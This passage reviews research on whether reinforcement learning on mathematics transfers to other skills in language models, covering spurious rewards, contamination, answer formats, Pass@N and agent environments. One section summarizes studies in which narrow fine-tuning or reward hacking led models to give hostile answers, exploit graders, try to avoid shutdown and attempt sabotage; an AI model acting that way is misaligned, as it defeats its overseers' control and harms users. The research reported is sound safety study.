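One control that takes almost no extra work is to compare the trained model with the base model given examples in its prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if RL improves reasoning, the trained model should at least win this comparison. Another control is to train on other subjects, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiment. On MATH500, training on mathematics added 25.7 points and training on the other subjects added 21.1 on average, so only about 4.6 points depended on the problems being mathematical. This control also removes any real benefit that all the subjects share, as did Thorndike's comparison of school subjects in 1924.

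In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how RL works, not whether it transfers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, on the same problems with different rewards, including format and random rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
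| The base model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing: each attempt had a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | +13.8 |

Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained depended on rewarding correct answers, because training with random rewards produced the other 21.4. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the base model would have credited all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers.

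The result did not hold on every benchmark or model. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Shao and colleagues therefore warned against drawing conclusions about RL from Qwen models alone.

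### Why random rewards can help

A random reward is as likely to discourage a good answer as to encourage it, so on average it should not improve the model. Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that the training might have strengthened. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. These answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for its other answers. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Making it begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models, whose answers were no more accurate when they used code.

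They suggested that clipping, a detail of GRPO, could explain how random rewards strengthen a habit. Clipping limits how much one round of updates can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This lets the tokens a model already tends to write gain more probability than rare ones.

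Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Random rewards often improved the model with clipping switched off. They also raised the score of a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its training became unstable.

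Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because they produce few wrong answers for a random reward to encourage. If *n* of *G* attempts are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

expected loss = *n*(*G* − *n*) ÷ *G*

With 16 attempts, the expected loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 if only 2 are. In every case it equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards give correct answers no net encouragement on average. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why their scores rise.

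Contamination is another possibility. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that only correct rewards produced steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training with false rewards made the answers to MATH-500 problems more predictable to the Qwen model but the full text less predictable, as one would expect if the model was recalling answers. They found signs of the same contamination in Qwen3-8B. Huan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested other sizes of Qwen3 on MATH-500, so part of the 18-point gain from practising puzzles could be better recall of mathematics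 answers.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems that it could not have memorized. The study compared a version from the end of pretraining with one from slightly later, after the developers had begun a second stage of training on selected, higher-quality text. Both versions learned from the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one 13.7. Since the attempts and rewards were identical, the difference must lie in what each version could already do.

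In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so training must have brought out an ability it already had. However, the best runs can be far from typical. In the first experiment, one run reached 80% in a group whose average gain was only 4.5 points, so anyone who uses random rewards as a control will need many runs.

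*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping. Which explanation is correct matters less for research on transfer, because under each of them a large gain can come from something already in the base model, whether a habit, a memory or a dormant ability. A rise in a model's law score after RL on mathematics therefore does not by itself show that the model learned anything from mathematics that is useful in law.

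### Where the model writes its answer

A score can also rise without any change in the answers. Suppose a base model answers a multiple-choice question by writing "The correct answer is B", and the trained model writes B inside a box, as it learned to do in mathematics. A scoring program that reads only the box will mark only the trained model's answer correct.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much answer format contributes to these apparent gains. Lyu gave multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science to four 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL on mathematics, and to their base models. The average gain was 22.5 points when the responses were scored with programs from public code. It was only 4.0 points when the same responses were scored with a program that accepted an answer in either the box or the text, so 82% of the apparent gain came from format. When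 language models scored a sample of the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

The share of the gain due to format varies greatly between models and scoring programs. For a model with 32 billion parameters it was about 2%, because the base model already used the box when asked. The format effect was also smaller when the scoring program looked for letters in the text as well. Lyu generated new responses and did not reanalyse published results, so the 82% can't simply be subtracted from the gains that Huan or Yang and their colleagues report. But all three transfer experiments had scores far below what guessing would produce, which suggests that format affected those results too.

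### How the results fit together

The table compares the effects of RL on mathematics in the three experiments, in percentage points. A dash means the researchers reported no comparable test.

| Test subject | Huan and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +42.7 (AIME 2024) | +4.0 (AIME 2024) | +25.7 (MATH500) |
| Programming | +10.9 | +2.8 | – |
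| Science | +15.1 | – | +9.0 |
| Medicine | +2.6 | about +2 and −3 (two tests) | – |
| Law | – | −0.1 | – |
| Logic puzzles | – | – | +9.0 |

The experiments agree more on how the subjects rank than on how large the gains are. Mathematics practice helped with programming in both experiments that tested it, but did little for medicine or law. This roughly fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the mix of reasoning steps in mathematics is closer to that in code than to that in the knowledge-heavy tests. Learning to plan an argument better also doesn't give a model facts it never learned, such as how two drugs interact.

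The size of the gains depends heavily on the base model. Huan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues started with models fresh from pretraining, which had the most to gain from learning to reason at length and answer in a standard form. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to imitate a much stronger model's reasoning, and when they selected existing models, they excluded any whose base had only been pretrained. Their models may therefore have already had much of the general benefit that RL provides. In their study, the same training in mathematics lowered one model's scores in other subjects and raised another's, so the base model can even change the direction of the effect.

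The results are closer to the piecemeal view, with gains in neighbouring subjects and little beyond them. They do not fit the strongest form of the general-ability view, in which a model that improves at one hard task improves at everything. One model gained 26 points in mathematics but remained at 30% on a logic test that another copy could learn almost perfectly. The main exception is the mathematics score, which rose after training on any subject, but that gain looks more like training bringing out an ability the model already had than a new ability carrying over from another subject.

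A better test would be to train one group of models on mathematics with correct rewards and another on the same problems with random rewards, repeating each run many times. The two groups would then be compared on law and medicine, using a scoring program that can read answers in any format. Testing Amodei's claim as well would require repeating the comparison with models trained on many subjects at once and tested on several others left out of the training.

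## What the training changes inside a model

Transfer depends partly on whether RL raises scores by teaching the model new methods or by making it use old ones more often. A stronger preference for an old method helps only on tasks where that method works, and it hurts performance on tasks that need a different one.

### More reliable, but less varied

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts each, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the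 problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt (Pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell.

Base models could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that their RL-trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL helps a model find solutions it could already produce but teaches no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model regardless of how many attempts each was allowed. The pattern with RL also appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's Pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its Pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

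Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which for a solution of *T* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ *T*) × sum of log P(token))

where P is the probability that the base model gives to each token. A low value means that the base model finds the text predictable, and the trained model's solutions scored as low as the base model's own more typical ones. This evidence is weaker than the Pass@N results. It covers only two problems, and an average over a long text can hide one decisive step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model would choose one of them only once in a million times. That token raises the perplexity by just 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the solution.

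### Lucky answers and short training runs

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that Pass@N gives credit for lucky answers. A program that picked AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possible ones would have about a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. They therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024, but showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the model trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains many physics problems and answers in freer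 forms.

Luck probably explains part of the base models' advantage. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the lead that RL gave a model on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at 8 attempts to 1.2 at 128. On LiveCodeBench, where a program has to pass a set of tests, the lead at 128 attempts was still 5 points. But luck can't explain all of the advantage, because Yue and colleagues found base models overtaking trained ones in programming too. They also read one base model's correct answers to the hardest school word problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25.

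Other researchers suspected that the training runs were too short or explored too little. ProRL, a project at Nvidia, extended RL to thousands of steps and reported that models then found new kinds of solution, but its gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, and the model's mathematics scores began to rise again. They argue that when training makes successful attempts more probable, it can take probability away from everything else, including correct answers the model didn't produce in that round. With 512 attempts, the model misses fewer correct answers. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 attempts to 32, which raised Pass@N slightly but not enough to keep the trained model ahead.

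Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that coverage may shrink first and grow later. In their analysis, the expected change in a token's score at each step is proportional to its current probability. Training therefore at first strengthens common choices that work and hardly affects rare ones. Once the common choices are close to their maximum, an occasional success with a rarer and better choice has more influence.

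More training does not always help, though. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the loss to continued practice on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further practice can't improve Pass@256 on that problem, but it narrows the range of solutions the model produces. In the paper's main run, the model went through the same training problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average Pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

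When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, Pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the base model. Even in ordinary training, the model came to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. Some of the gains may be chance, since 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the risk of losses from RL is highest for problems that the base model solves only through repeated attempts.

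### What pretraining has to supply

It is hard to tell whether RL taught a model something new unless we know what the model had seen before. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore pretrained their own small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They accepted an answer only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

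RL improved Pass@1 but never Pass@128 on problems of the length the models had seen in pretraining. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised Pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. A second experiment changed the stories the problems were set in, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Half of the RL problems used a setting that was rare in pretraining. The model learned to solve much longer problems in that setting if simple ones had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but it did not if they had made up 0.1% or less.

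These results account for much of the disagreement. They also fit Yang and colleagues' suggestion that RL mostly brings out mathematics the model met in pretraining, while the model has more to learn on less familiar tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar difference in ordinary models. RL raised Pass@N on zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles that are probably less common in pretraining text. On AIME, the smaller of two base models matched its trained version when given enough attempts, but the larger one did not.

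The distinction between learning and becoming more consistent is also not always clear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL produces new solutions by improving a model at sub-tasks it can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time, even though it has learned no new step.

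Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect reasoning errors from the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter model at 13 stages of RL. A probe that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage, with no clear trend, so the model's internal representation of errors had not become noticeably sharper. The clearest change was in the model's activity at the final answer. But Pass@1 rose by only 3.3 points in this run, so there may have been little to detect, and a simple probe can miss a complicated change.

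### Which methods a trained model uses

Cheng and colleagues studied transfer, Pass@N and the choice of method in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from the collection Huan and colleagues used. They also trained a copy of each model by SFT on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points.

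| Test | Qwen, RL | Gemma, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +18.8 | +2.5 | +48.7 | +5.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +5.9 | +0.3 | −10.6 | −21.6 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 | −9.1 | −17.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −5.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 | −19.7 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −4.9 |
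| ToolUse (calling software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 | −26.8 | −34.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 | +16.7 | −9.1 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | +41.8 | +26.3 | −10.2 | −50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 | −45.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | −6.7 | −1.0 | −35.8 | −61.2 |

After the same RL training, one model's score rose and the other's fell on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Hu and colleagues found a similar split between two base models. Gemma's results are less informative, because it gained at most 4.4 points on any mathematics test and may not have learned enough for much to transfer.

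Some of the losses came from new behaviors. One ToolUse question asks for five facts about axolotls, a kind of salamander. The Qwen base model made one correct request to the right tool and stopped. The trained model made the same request but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, which made its answer wrong.

To see how RL changed Qwen's methods, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before and after training. Another language model described the method behind each answer and grouped answers that used the same one. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods and the trained model used only one of them. The count includes methods that don't work, so part of the drop may be because the trained model used fewer of those.

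12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. RL did not necessarily create those methods, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some methods missing from the first, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 12.7% is due to training.

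Pass@N rose in some cases and fell in others. BoxNet, in the table below, is a planning puzzle in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

| Model and test | Pass@1, before and after RL | Pass@1024, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
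| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The changes in Pass@1024 on AIME are too small to interpret. Each change comes from two of the 30 questions, and three of those four questions depended on only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. The BoxNet gains are more convincing. On one puzzle, the Gemma base model failed all 1,024 attempts, so its true success rate was probably below 0.3%. After training only on mathematics, it succeeded 749 times. Its Pass@1 on BoxNet still fell because it became less reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

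### How a preference for one method spreads

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which the language model first chooses a method from a fixed list and then carries it out. RL makes the methods that work on the training problems more probable. This change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the language model represents it similarly to the training problems, which the theory calls feature overlap. For example, suppose training on one problem makes a method four times as likely relative to another method. On a new problem with an overlap of one half, the first method becomes 4^0.5, or two, times as likely relative to the other.

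The transfer theorem describes what happens after very long training. For each new problem, the favoured methods are the ones with the most support from the training problems, where similar problems count for more. The model ends up using only those methods, and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them:

chance of choosing a working method = base probability of methods that are favoured and work ÷ base probability of all favoured methods

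Suppose a base model chooses method A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and training favours A and B equally. Training eliminates C, and A and B divide its share in proportion to their original probabilities. A rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and B to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375. If the model always carries out its chosen method correctly, its success rate on a task that needs B rises from 0.3 to 0.375, even if it never practised that task. On a task that needs C, its success rate falls from 0.2 to zero, although the base model had a 97% chance of solving that task at least once in 16 attempts. On a benchmark where most tasks need A or B and a few need C, Pass@1 therefore rises while Pass@N falls.

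Coverage can also grow without any new method. Suppose the only method that works on a puzzle has a probability of 0.0005 before training, and all the favoured methods together, including this one, have a probability of 0.01. If training shifts all the probability onto the favoured methods and keeps their relative proportions, the working method's probability rises to 0.05. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts then rises from about 40% to almost 100%, which would look like a new ability.

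The theorem depends on strong assumptions. All tasks share one finite list of methods, and every method starts with a nonzero probability. The language model's representation of problems stays fixed during training, and practice on one training problem doesn't affect the others. Training continues until the probabilities settle, with only a very weak penalty for moving away from the base model. In the example, A and B must also have exactly equal support, because otherwise the method with less support would eventually disappear. To predict success rates as well as choices, Cheng and colleagues also assume that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a method on the new task.

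The theory assumes that RL teaches no new skills, so it can't settle whether RL does. It does show that a change in preferences is enough to produce gains on some tasks, losses on others, and either higher or lower Pass@N. Better execution may also contribute, and the experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that it does when training problems are slightly too hard for the base model.

The theory resembles the theory of identical elements, with shared methods as the elements. It also explains how training on one task can make a model worse at another, which happens when the model represents the two similarly but they need different methods. Some of Thorndike and Woodworth's volunteers likewise got worse at judging other shapes after practising on rectangles. The two theories have the same weakness, since nobody has a list of a model's methods before the experiment. Cheng and colleagues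 did not measure the overlap between tasks and use it to predict which scores would rise. That would be a much stronger test than explaining the scores afterwards.

### Why imitation forgets more

RL rewards any method that reaches the correct answer, while SFT trains the model to reproduce the one method in each worked solution. Suppose methods A and B work on the training problems and C doesn't, but the solutions always use A. In the theory, SFT eventually eliminates B as well as C, so the model also fails on tasks that need B, whereas RL keeps B and makes it slightly more common. The effect of SFT also depends on which model wrote the solutions. Here it was a Qwen model, whose solutions probably suited the Qwen student better. After SFT, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on 10.

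Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found a similar difference when they tested separate skills such as calculating, recalling facts and listing every possible case. Models trained by RL remained fairly even across skills, while those trained by SFT became very good at one or two and fell below the base model at others. Both methods changed a similar proportion of the models' parameters, so the amount of change does not explain the difference.

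As in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, some of the apparent forgetting is probably a change in how the model answers. Both SFT models scored zero on HaluEval and on a science test that capped answers at 4,096 tokens, a limit that a model can easily reach once it has learned to think at length. HeadQA and MC-TACO avoid this problem because Cheng and colleagues scored them by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, which requires no written response. On those two tests, Qwen improved after SFT and Gemma's losses were among its smallest. Much of the knowledge that seemed lost may therefore still be in the model.

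Imitating a stronger model's solutions can also teach a model methods that it would rarely or never find by itself. This is why Qwen reached 63.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT, compared with 33.1% after RL.

### When narrow training changes conduct everywhere

Narrow training can affect a model's answers on almost any subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. Training on the flawed code did not have this effect when the requests explained that the code was for a computer security class. The effect therefore came from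 the apparent willingness to harm a user who had asked for ordinary help, not from the code itself.

Training a model on examples of gaming a task can have a similar result. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless examples of exploiting a flawed grading rule. The models went on to exploit other graders, and GPT-4.1 also tried to avoid being shut down and described wanting to rule as a dictator. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other behavior changed much less.

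In these examples, training on a narrow set of tasks had very broad effects, but the training spread a kind of conduct rather than a competence. After pretraining, a model can already imitate malicious writers and produce harmful advice, so further training only has to make it do so more often. Almost any request can be answered more or less honestly and helpfully, so one change in how honest and helpful a model tends to be can affect its answers about medicine, money and politics.

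A model can give bad medical advice without learning any medicine, but to give better advice it needs the relevant facts and a method that suits the case. There are also usually far more ways to give a harmful answer than a correct one.

Some habits, such as checking an answer before giving it, belong partly to both categories. They could spread as widely as dishonesty, but they improve answers only where the model has the knowledge needed to detect its mistakes.

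## Which training tasks help beyond themselves

A habit such as checking an answer can help with many kinds of work, but a model learns it only if its training rewards it. Developers therefore want to know which training tasks teach habits that carry over to other tasks. The choice matters most for agents, models that act over many steps to do things like browse a website or run software, because their training environments are expensive to build.

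### Realistic worlds and abstract puzzles

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, compared four environments that describe the world to the agent in text. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request. In ALFWorld, it does household chores such as slicing an apple, and in SciWorld, it does similar but harder tasks in a laboratory. Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by RL in one environment at a time, then tested it in the others. The table gives success rates in per cent.

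| RL training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each kind of training greatly improved performance in its own environment and reduced it in all the others, so the study effectively compares which training lowers other scores the least. Sokoban training lowered the SciWorld score by 5 points, while training on the more realistic ALFWorld lowered it by 8. Liu and colleagues report this difference as stronger generalization from Sokoban.

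Liu and colleagues found that training tasks tended to do less damage when they gave the agent more information to read at each step and when they needed more planning. They measured information by the average length of the descriptions, and planning by the average number of steps, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50. Sokoban and SciWorld have long descriptions and need long plans. WebShop has long descriptions but needs less planning, and ALFWorld's descriptions are about half as long as the others'. How realistic a task was did not predict the results.

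With only four environments, many other properties would explain the results equally well, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". One alternative is that a model forgets more when it learns more. ALFWorld training produced the largest gain in its own environment and did the most damage elsewhere, while SciWorld training produced the smallest gain and did the least damage. To test this, the researchers trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there exceeded ALFWorld's. The WebShop score was still higher after the longer Sokoban training than after ALFWorld training (36.9% against 30.5%). But the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below its level after ALFWorld training, so the study's best-known example no longer holds when both models have learned a lot.

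A further experiment gives better evidence that information matters. Liu and colleagues left the tasks and rewards unchanged but added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the training attempts. Scores in the other environments were higher with the added text than without it in 11 of 15 comparisons, and lower in three. After WebShop training, for example, the ALFWorld score was 25.8% with the added text and 17.0% without it. The 25.8% was the only one of the 15 scores with added text to exceed its level before RL, so the text mostly reduced the losses caused by training.

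Written reasoning had a much larger effect in some cases. When the model chose actions without first writing out its reasoning, ALFWorld training still raised its ALFWorld score by 51 points, but its WebShop score dropped to 1.0%. A model can apparently learn to act well in one environment through shortcuts that are useless in another, and reasoning in words makes this less likely.

### Differences of interface

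Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment with five environments and found small gains where Liu and colleagues had mostly found losses. They trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, and in the other four by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. Training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by about 6 points, whereas in Liu and colleagues' study it had lowered that score. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues' model had already been trained on WebShop and so had more skill to lose.

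Transfer within an environment was far stronger. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Hard tasks were those the untrained model usually failed, but they used the same pages and commands as the easy ones.

Transfer between environments depended heavily on the pairing. Training on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details and picked out the relevant facts from long pages of results. The two tasks clearly share a component, but WebShop training raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points, so sharing a component does not guarantee equal benefits in both directions.

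Training on BabyAI, a simple grid world that lists the available actions at every step, lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to rely on the list, which WebShop does not provide. They also found that skills transferred less easily to ALFWorld and SearchQA than to the other environments, and they attribute this to strict rules for commands and uninformative feedback. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent with the wrong habits gets no hint about how to correct them.

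These explanations come from reading the agents' failures. An experiment that changed only the interface would be more convincing. Researchers could train one model on BabyAI with the list of actions and another without it. If Xi and colleagues are right, the model trained without the list should do much better in WebShop.

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL on mathematics problems to teach a seven-billion-parameter model to run Python code, then let it use the same tool and answer format in other subjects. Its average on three broader tests rose to 53.2%, compared with 44.7% for the untrained model without the tool and 38.7% with it, so knowing how to use the tool clearly mattered. But the gain on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, was only 3.2 points, and the other two tests contain many problems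 where calculation helps. Three models that other researchers had trained to use code for mathematics averaged between 48.9% and 52.1%, so keeping the tool and answer format the same probably contributed little beyond the tool training itself.

### Environments that imitate office work

Companies that build realistic environments report more encouraging results. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools, where the agent handles customer support. After one training pass through 1,000 of its tasks, GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, completed 36.8% of the held-out tasks, up from 25.4%. Surge AI, which built the environment, supplies training data and environments to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such training transfers.

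Surge AI also tried training on a broader collection of office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers, this time using SFT and then RL on a Qwen model. The table shows the gains in percentage points. Toolathlon consists of long tasks across 32 applications, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

| Test | After Corecraft | After the office collection |
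|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same environment | +11.4 | +17.3 |
| Toolathlon | +6.8 | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | +7.4 (retail only) | +5.3 |
| BFCL | +2.0 and +4.5 (two parts) | +3.5 |

Training on the office collection raised scores on outside tests by between a fifth and just over half as much as on held-out tasks. Some of the outside tests are fairly close to the training tasks. The retail part of τ²-Bench, for example, is customer service for a shop, much like Corecraft. The office collection's full name, "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", suggests that the largest outside gain came on the test most like the training.

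The best evidence of wider transfer is that training on Corecraft improved results on Toolathlon, whose tasks include managing servers and marking coursework. Much of the gain was in reliability. Out of 108 tasks, the number the model completed in all three attempts rose from 10 to 19, while the number it completed at least once rose from 32 to 38. Surge AI noticed a change in behavior that could produce such a gain. Before training on the office collection, its Qwen model often gathered the right information but never wrote the file the task asked for. Afterwards, it usually finished the job. This habit is useful in almost any office task, so it could improve results on many of them without the model learning anything new about the work.

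*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* credits realism, varied tasks and detailed marking against expert-written criteria for the transfer. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these features from those of RL in general, because it included no second model trained on artificial tasks with the same tools. The paper leaves that comparison to future work. Liu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that realism is essential, although their model was much smaller and their environments were simpler.

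### Chess

Chess lessons did not improve English children's school results, but language models differ from children in ways that could help or hurt transfer. *ChessArena* (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on chess with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before training, the model played worse than a program that chose legal moves at random. Training raised its rating from 1335 to 1776, still well below the 2220 of Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players.

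The trained model also improved on AIME 2025, the programming test LiveCodeBench and ZebraLogic, a collection of puzzles about which person lives in which house. On other benchmarks it did about as well as before. The researchers compared RL with and without chess data, a form of active control, and found that including chess helped with programming. They also found that the model gained more on ZebraLogic from RL if it had first learned to imitate chess solutions.

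Published examples of the chess model's ZebraLogic answers suggest that it learned to try a possibility and follow its consequences, which is useful in both chess and logic puzzles. The untrained model listed the clues, did little reasoning and gave a wrong solution. The chess model tried placing people in different houses and backtracked when it found contradictions, although in two of the examples it ran out of space before answering. Almost any training that rewards long, careful reasoning might have taught the same habit, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depended on chess.

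Even chess skill did not transfer well between versions of the game. The model's instructions normally included a list of legal moves. Without that list, 12% of its moves were illegal, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have relied partly on memorization.

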